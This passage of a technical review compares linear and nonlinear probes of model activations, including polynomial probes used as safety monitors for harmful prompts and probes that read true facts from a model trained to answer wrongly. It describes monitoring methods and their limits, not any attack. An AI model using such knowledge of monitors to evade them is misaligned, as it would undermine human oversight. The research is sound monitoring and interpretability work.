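A poor linear score can therefore have different causes in the two games. In Othello, the model held everything needed to work out the colour, and a hidden layer could combine it. In Sudoku, the model may simply not keep the contents of every cell in that vector. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained no nonlinear probes, so their results don't show whether the missing 20% is absent from the vector or stored nonlinearly. A hidden-layer probe for cell contents would help to decide, especially with more than the 5,120 training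 puzzles they used.

### Powers and ReLUs at equal size

The exact rules of the board games made it possible to work out what a nonlinear probe was doing, but no such rules define whether a prompt is harmful. Oldfield and colleagues compared probes for detecting harmful prompts on four language models, using WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get past safety measures. They averaged each prompt's token vectors into a single vector z.

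Their main probe is a fifth-degree polynomial:

w·z + b + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

where the power k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Apart from the linear part, this is a hidden layer with 256 units, 64 for each power. On Gemma 3 27B, where z has 5,376 coordinates, the probe has 1,381,889 parameters. The ReLU network that they matched to it has 1,382,147, which works out at 257 hidden units. The comparison therefore changes the activation function while keeping the width almost constant.

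The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts, as percentages averaged over five training runs. The quadratic column reports results for the one-vector probe that Oldfield and colleagues call "bilinear".

| Model | Linear | Quadratic | ReLU hidden layer | Fifth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
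| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial scores higher than the ReLU network on all four models, but only by 0.09 to 0.71 points. It beats the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The quadratic probe does worse than the linear one on Qwen3, which is possible because it has no linear term, so it does not include the linear probe as a special case.

### Adding one degree at a time

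Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial in stages. They first fit a linear probe and freeze its weights. They then add the squared terms and train only the new weights, so that the sum of the two parts predicts the labels. After freezing those weights, they add the cubed terms, and so on up to degree 5. Cutting the polynomial off after any degree leaves a working probe. When they train all the terms together instead, the shortened versions are unreliable.

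This procedure also lets the monitor compute the linear part first, stop there if the prediction is already confident, and compute the higher terms only for uncertain prompts. Often this was about as accurate as using the whole polynomial every time, while needing only slightly more computation on average than the linear probe, because the linear part was enough for most prompts.

Training in stages shows how much each degree adds to a fixed linear score. It does not show the best a quadratic probe could do, because training the linear and squared parts together might give different linear weights.

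The squared terms can also be broken down exactly into pairs of coordinates. The contribution of coordinates i and j to the score is

cᵢⱼ = 2 zᵢzⱼ Σᵣ λ₂ᵣ u₂ᵣ[i] u₂ᵣ[j]

For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the linear and squared parts on Gemma gave a total score of 18.11. Coordinate 4830 added 0.005 each with coordinates 2483 and 4916, and subtracted 0.002 with coordinate 1960. These were among the largest contributions from more than 14 million pairs, but reaching the total would take about 3,600 contributions of 0.005.

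Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these attributions are dense and hard to read. They suggest using a sparser set of features, or training the probe to use only a few pairs. The pairs also depend on the coordinate system, as do the single coordinates that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues selected. A ReLU probe also allows an exact breakdown, because for any one prompt it is a linear probe with known weights, although those weights change from one region of its input space to the next.

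### How much a one-point gain can support

The test set has 1,700 prompts. If two equally good probes disagreed on 5% of them, chance alone would produce accuracy differences with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Averaging over five training runs doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test prompts. The prompts are also the same for all four language models, so the polynomial's lead on all four is weaker evidence than leads on four separate test sets would be. Most of its leads over the ReLU network are too small to distinguish from chance.

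The gains over the linear probe are larger on gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.2 3B, but at least one of them depends on the choice of layer. The main comparison used layer 16 or 20 of Llama, and the gap there was 1.24 points. In a separate sweep over six layers, the linear and polynomial probes both did best on the validation data at layer 12, where they scored 84.62 and 84.78 on the test set, a gap of 0.16 points. Tuning may also have contributed to the gains, since Oldfield and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for the nonlinear probes and six for the linear one.

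All these gaps are small compared with the drop from validation to test data, which was 9 to 13 points for every probe. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe's extra terms gave it a lead of 1.85 points over the linear probe on the validation data, a random part of the original training set, but only 0.04 points on the test set.

The best evidence for the polynomial probe's extra terms comes from a different dataset, ToxicChat. With both probes trained on WildGuardMix at one layer of Gemma, the polynomial probe detected 82.2% of toxic prompts and the linear probe 78.7%. The polynomial probe also wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts, 8.0% against 12.5%. Changing the decision threshold would improve one of these rates but worsen the other, so the polynomial probe separated the two classes better. The gain is worthwhile for a safety monitor, though it comes from one model and one layer.

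This gain is weak evidence about how the model represents harm. As with Lee and Kondor's probes for singular subjects, the products may only be combining noisy evidence. In Othello, a gain of 20 points came from the choice of label, so a gain of one point on a loosely defined label can't establish that the model has a nonlinear code. There is also no single product to look for, because polynomials with one term per degree often failed to improve on the linear probe, and Oldfield and colleagues recommend at least 32.

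The small gains do not rule out a nonlinear code. An average over all prompts can hide a larger effect on a few of them, and on Gemma the polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe for prompts about private information and social stereotypes. Averaging the token vectors can also erase a nonlinear code before it reaches the probe. Suppose each token has two features, a and b. Two tokens with features (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), and so do two tokens with (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The product ab is +1 for both tokens in the first pair and −1 for both in the second, but no probe on the averages can tell the pairs apart. Applying the probe to each token and then averaging the scores would preserve the difference.

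## Testing whether the model uses what a nonlinear probe finds

A probe that detects harmful prompts can be useful even if the model doesn't use the pattern it finds. Claims about how the model works need more evidence, because high accuracy shows only that a probe can recover a property from h. For example, a sentence largely determines its syntax tree, so a probe may be able to recover the tree from any vector that preserves the sentence, even if no later layer uses the tree. To test whether the model uses a property, researchers change h and observe the output, as in the shuffling experiment on DINOv2. The syntax studies in this section use the probe to determine how to change h.

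### Editing a representation through a probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on an input up to some layer and record h.
2. Choose a different answer for the probe, such as "plural" instead of "singular".
3. Keep the probe's weights fixed and change h in small steps, following the gradient of the probe's loss, until the probe gives the chosen answer.
4. Put the edited vector back and run the remaining layers.
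5. Compare the output with the original output.

If the edit changes the model's output in the way expected for the property, the later layers depend on something that the edit changed. If only the probe's prediction changes, the model may not use the property, or the edit may have missed the form in which the model uses it.

A linear probe's gradient is w for every input, so edits that follow it always move h parallel to w. With a bilinear probe, the gradient for hᵢ is Ahⱼ, which depends on the other token. A probe with one hidden ReLU layer has a different gradient in each of its linear regions. In a model trained on Othello, changing a square from "mine" to "yours" means moving the activation in one fixed direction, but changing it from black to white means moving in opposite directions on alternate moves, because "mine" switches between black and white.

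The next table shows made-up edits to a vector (a, b) whose entries are normally near ±1. The linear probe reads b alone. The other two probes detect whether a and b agree, one using the product ab and the other using the two-unit ReLU score |a + b| − 1. Each edit takes very small steps and stops when the probe's score reaches −1.

| Start | Linear probe, b | Product probe, ab | ReLU probe |
|---|---|---|---|
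| (1.0, 0.9) | (1.0, −1.0) | (1.05, −0.95) | (0.05, −0.05) |
| (0.9, 1.0) | (0.9, −1.0) | (−0.95, 1.05) | (−0.05, 0.05) |

With the product probe, a tiny difference in the starting point determines which feature changes sign. With the ReLU probe, the vector ends near (0, 0), where no normal input lies, yet the probe assigns it the same confidence as (1, −1). If a later layer multiplies a by b, the product is almost zero for this vector, so the output may not change as expected even though the model uses agreement. Both probes classify the four normal points perfectly, so their accuracy doesn't reveal these problems.

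### Ambiguous sentences in BERT

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edited BERT's vectors for sentences with two valid parses. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word can be "was" if only the dog was falling, or "were" if the boy was falling too. They made 243 such sentences and collected another 60 like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where "she" makes "the vet" the object of "scratched", while "immediately" makes it the subject of "ran".

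They trained Hewitt and Manning's depth and distance probes at every layer of a BERT-large model trained to fill in missing words. They also trained two distance probes that replace the linear map with a ReLU network of two or three layers. Then they edited each sentence's vectors toward each parse and measured how the probabilities of the missing words changed.

Edits through the three-layer network worked best. Editing toward the plural parse raised the probability of "were" and "are" at several layers, including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, those words were more probable after edits toward the plural parse than after edits toward the singular parse. In the second set of sentences, editing toward the adverb parse raised the probability of adverbs at layers 4 to 13. All these differences were significant at the 1% level, which is better evidence of their direction than of their size. Edits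 through the depth probe had no consistent effect.

Comparing the two parses controls well for general damage. Both edits start from the same vectors and use the same probe, so damage alone should not favour the word that fits the chosen parse. It is a weaker control for comparing probe families. Tucker and colleagues take the networks' advantage over the linear distance probe to suggest that the usual preference for simple probes may be misleading. But each edit ran until the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 updates, so edits through different probes could have moved the vectors by different amounts. Matching the size of the edits would show whether the networks found better directions or only moved the vectors further.

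The same method had little effect on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. For "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?", the choice of layer affected the answer more than the choice of parse did. The probes recovered syntax well from this model, and the edits changed the recovered trees as intended. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the model may not use this syntactic information, though they say their results can't prove it. An edit that satisfies the probe at an abnormal point, as in the table, could produce the same null result.

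### Parser states in GPT-2

Unlike BERT, GPT-2 processes text from left to right and must predict each word before the sentence's structure is settled. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GPT-2 keeps track of an unfinished parse. The probes imitate a parser that keeps pieces of the tree on a stack. At each step, the parser either links the top two pieces, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word.

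One probe calculates the probabilities of these actions from structural-probe distances and depths. Another concatenates the vectors of the head words of the top two pieces on the stack and passes them through a three-layer network. The third has no stack and attends to all the earlier words. The three-layer network recovered the most correct links, but the probe without a stack predicted individual actions better.

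The test sentences had ambiguous openings, such as "Even though the band left the party". Here "the party" can be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". Eisape and colleagues edited GPT-2's vectors toward one reading before the model produced the next word. Only edits through the network with a stack made continuations that fit that reading more likely, in both the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. The largest effect, at layer 2 of the small model, made continuations like "went on" about eight times as likely. (The paper gives this as 3 nats, but a factor of 8 is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of about 20.) Eisape and colleagues describe their effects as small in absolute terms.

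The controls were less successful. The researchers expected either edit to raise the probability of "that was raging", which fits both readings, and to leave the probability of a full stop, which fits neither, unchanged. The results did not follow this pattern, so the edits probably changed more than the choice between the two readings.

The edits worked better when 40% of the probe's inputs were randomly zeroed during training. Redundancy could explain this: if a model stores a property twice, as in Jiang's example, editing through an ordinary probe may change only one copy, whereas random zeroing forces the probe to use both.

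That the distance-based edits failed is only weak evidence that GPT-2 encodes parse states nonlinearly, because the three-layer network and the distance-based probe differ in depth, in number of weights, and in whether they assume that distance determines which words are linked. A low-rank bilinear probe for the parser's actions would separate these differences, since it learns a comparison but has no hidden layers.

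### Comparing a probe with the model's own features

Another approach is to first find what drives the model's predictions, then check whether the probe relies on it too. Hanna and Mueller (2024) did this in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, mainly with Pythia-70M. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set.

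A comma after "After the politician signed the bill" suggests that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller estimated how much each feature affects the difference between the model's probabilities for the two continuations. They found 65 influential features for this type of sentence and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song". Some detect subjects, objects or the ends of clauses, while many others only detect particular words. Turning the subject detectors on and the object detectors off, along with changes to the clause detectors, reversed the model's preference in the first type of sentence. The opposite changes reversed it in the second type. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

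They then trained hidden-layer probes like those of Eisape and colleagues to predict the link between the verb and the final noun. The probes gave moderate probability to both readings at every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. This alone doesn't show that the model represents both readings, because a well-calibrated probe should split its probability on an ambiguous sentence even if the vectors contain only the words. The features are better evidence, since detectors for both readings were active on the same sentences.

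Hanna and Mueller also traced the probe's output back to the features and found that the same ones were responsible. The probe therefore seems to read features that the model uses to predict the next word, even though Hanna and Mueller doubt that the model contains the parser that Eisape's probe assumes. The match covers only part of the mechanism. On a measure where 1 means that the selected features reproduce the full model's preference, the features scored 3.48 for the first type of sentence and 0.20 for the second.

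Whether a model uses a feature also depends on the task. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, correctly answered 71% to 83% of questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The features it used to answer had almost no overlap with those it used to predict the next word, and changing the syntactic features barely affected its accuracy. Tucker and colleagues' null result on question answering is consistent with this.

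### A bilinear form taken from the model

The editing studies train a probe on labels and then test whether the model uses what the probe found. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead derive the probe from the model's behaviour. They wanted to read facts such as "Alice lives in Laos" and "Bob lives in Peru" from the activations of Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Linear probes on single tokens identify the names and countries, and a bilinear form then matches each country to a name.

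The 2024 method relies on vectors that mark a name and its attribute as belonging together, from *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). It first erases these marks by estimating the average difference between those on the first and second names and moving both names to the midpoint. It does the same for the countries. The model can then only guess who lives where, with a probability of 0.5.

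Next, the method adds a small vector x to the first name and subtracts it from the second, and does the same to the countries with another vector, y. F(x, y) is the probability that the model now gives to the correct country, averaged over the two people. For small changes, suppose that

F(x, y) = ½ + p·x + q·y + xᵀHy

Differentiating with respect to x leaves p + Hy, and differentiating that with respect to y leaves only H, because the other terms depend on only one of the two changes. H is therefore the matrix of a bilinear score, and its entries measure how strongly the model's answer depends on a name and a country matching. Feng and colleagues keep the 50 strongest of 5,120 directions. Their final score is symmetric because it projects both tokens onto the same 50.

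A bilinear probe trained on labelled pairs would fit any directions that separate matching from non-matching pairs in its training data, whether or not the model uses them. It would also learn only from differences that occur in that data, so if every training text mentions two people, the labels provide no information about the mark on a third. The derivative also measures the model's response along directions in which the activations never vary across the training texts. The derivative method still needs some supervision, because erasing the marks and measuring F requires knowing which name and country belong together.

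Feng and colleagues tested the directions on texts about three people by swapping the parts of two names' vectors that lie in the 50-dimensional subspace. The model then attributed each person's country to the other. This worked for all three pairs, although they had found the directions using only texts about two people. Swapping the parts in random subspaces failed, whatever the subspace's size. *Distributed alignment search*, which trains a subspace so that swaps produce the desired answers, worked for the first and second people but not for the second and third.

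They then used the form to read six facts from each text about two people. The table gives the average Jaccard index, which is the number of correctly predicted facts divided by the number of distinct facts in the true and predicted lists combined.

| Text | Asking the model | Form from the model | Trained-swap subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
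| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 | – | – |

If a probe finds every name and attribute but pairs them at random, it gets about three of the six facts right. The predicted and true lists then share three of nine distinct facts, for an index of 0.33. The trained-swap subspace scores only slightly higher, although swapping it can change the model's answers. A subspace that works for interventions can therefore be nearly useless for reading out which attribute belongs to which name. The comparison does not show how well a bilinear probe trained on labels would do, because Feng and colleagues do not report one and the trained-swap subspace was not optimised for matching.

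In the last two rows, the activations still contain the correct pairings when the answers are wrong. However, the form does not reliably distinguish the second person from the third in longer texts, even though swaps between them work, and it partly reflects the order in which the text mentions people and attributes. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models* (2024) finds a low-rank subspace that mainly encodes this order and determines which attribute the model assigns to an entity, so the form's sensitivity to order may come from the model's own encoding.

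Training on labels can also work well. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* trains a projection to predict which entity an attribute belongs to, using the entity's number in the text as the label. This projection did better than the form derived from the model at matching people to genders that contradict stereotypes about their jobs.

### When any algorithm fits any network

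An intervention is convincing only if it could have failed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that one common test almost never fails when it allows unrestricted nonlinear maps. The test compares a network with a proposed algorithm that has internal variables, such as "the first two inputs are equal". An invertible *alignment map* converts h into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. Researchers replace a variable's coordinates with those from another input, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same replacement. Distributed alignment search is the version of this test that uses a linear map.

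The theorem says that an alignment map with a perfect score exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
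- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map as a kind of lookup table. Every coordinate has a different value for every normal activation vector, so a single coordinate identifies the whole input. Exchanging coordinates between inputs creates combinations that no normal input has, and the map can send each of these to any unused activation vector that produces the required output. The intervention succeeds because the map was constructed to produce the required outputs, using activations that the network never reaches by itself.

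In experiments, flexible maps also succeeded without the last condition. The inputs were sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". A reversible network with several layers, used as the alignment map, scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps approached a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. On a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the most flexible map exceeded 80% before the network was trained.

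The theorem doesn't extend to low-rank, bilinear or quadratic maps, or to hidden layers of fixed width. It relies on a lookup table that assigns separate values to an unlimited number of inputs, which no family with a fixed, finite number of weights can do in general. But an experiment has a finite number of inputs, and a restricted family with enough weights can still memorise them. For example, the full quadratic probe at d = 4,096 is formally restricted but can fit almost 17 million random labels.

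The training objective also matters. An alignment map is trained directly on the network's outputs after each intervention, so training can find activations that produce the right answer. Tucker and colleagues and Eisape and colleagues trained their probes only on parses. Those probes could still produce abnormal activations, but their training did not favour activations that make the model output a particular word. Choosing the layer or the amount of random zeroing by the size of the effect allows a little selection for the desired output, though far less than training a whole map does.

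A practical check is to test on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map scored poorly when the test names differed from the training names. Feng and colleagues derived their bilinear form from one set of names and countries and tested swaps on another, and the swaps still worked.
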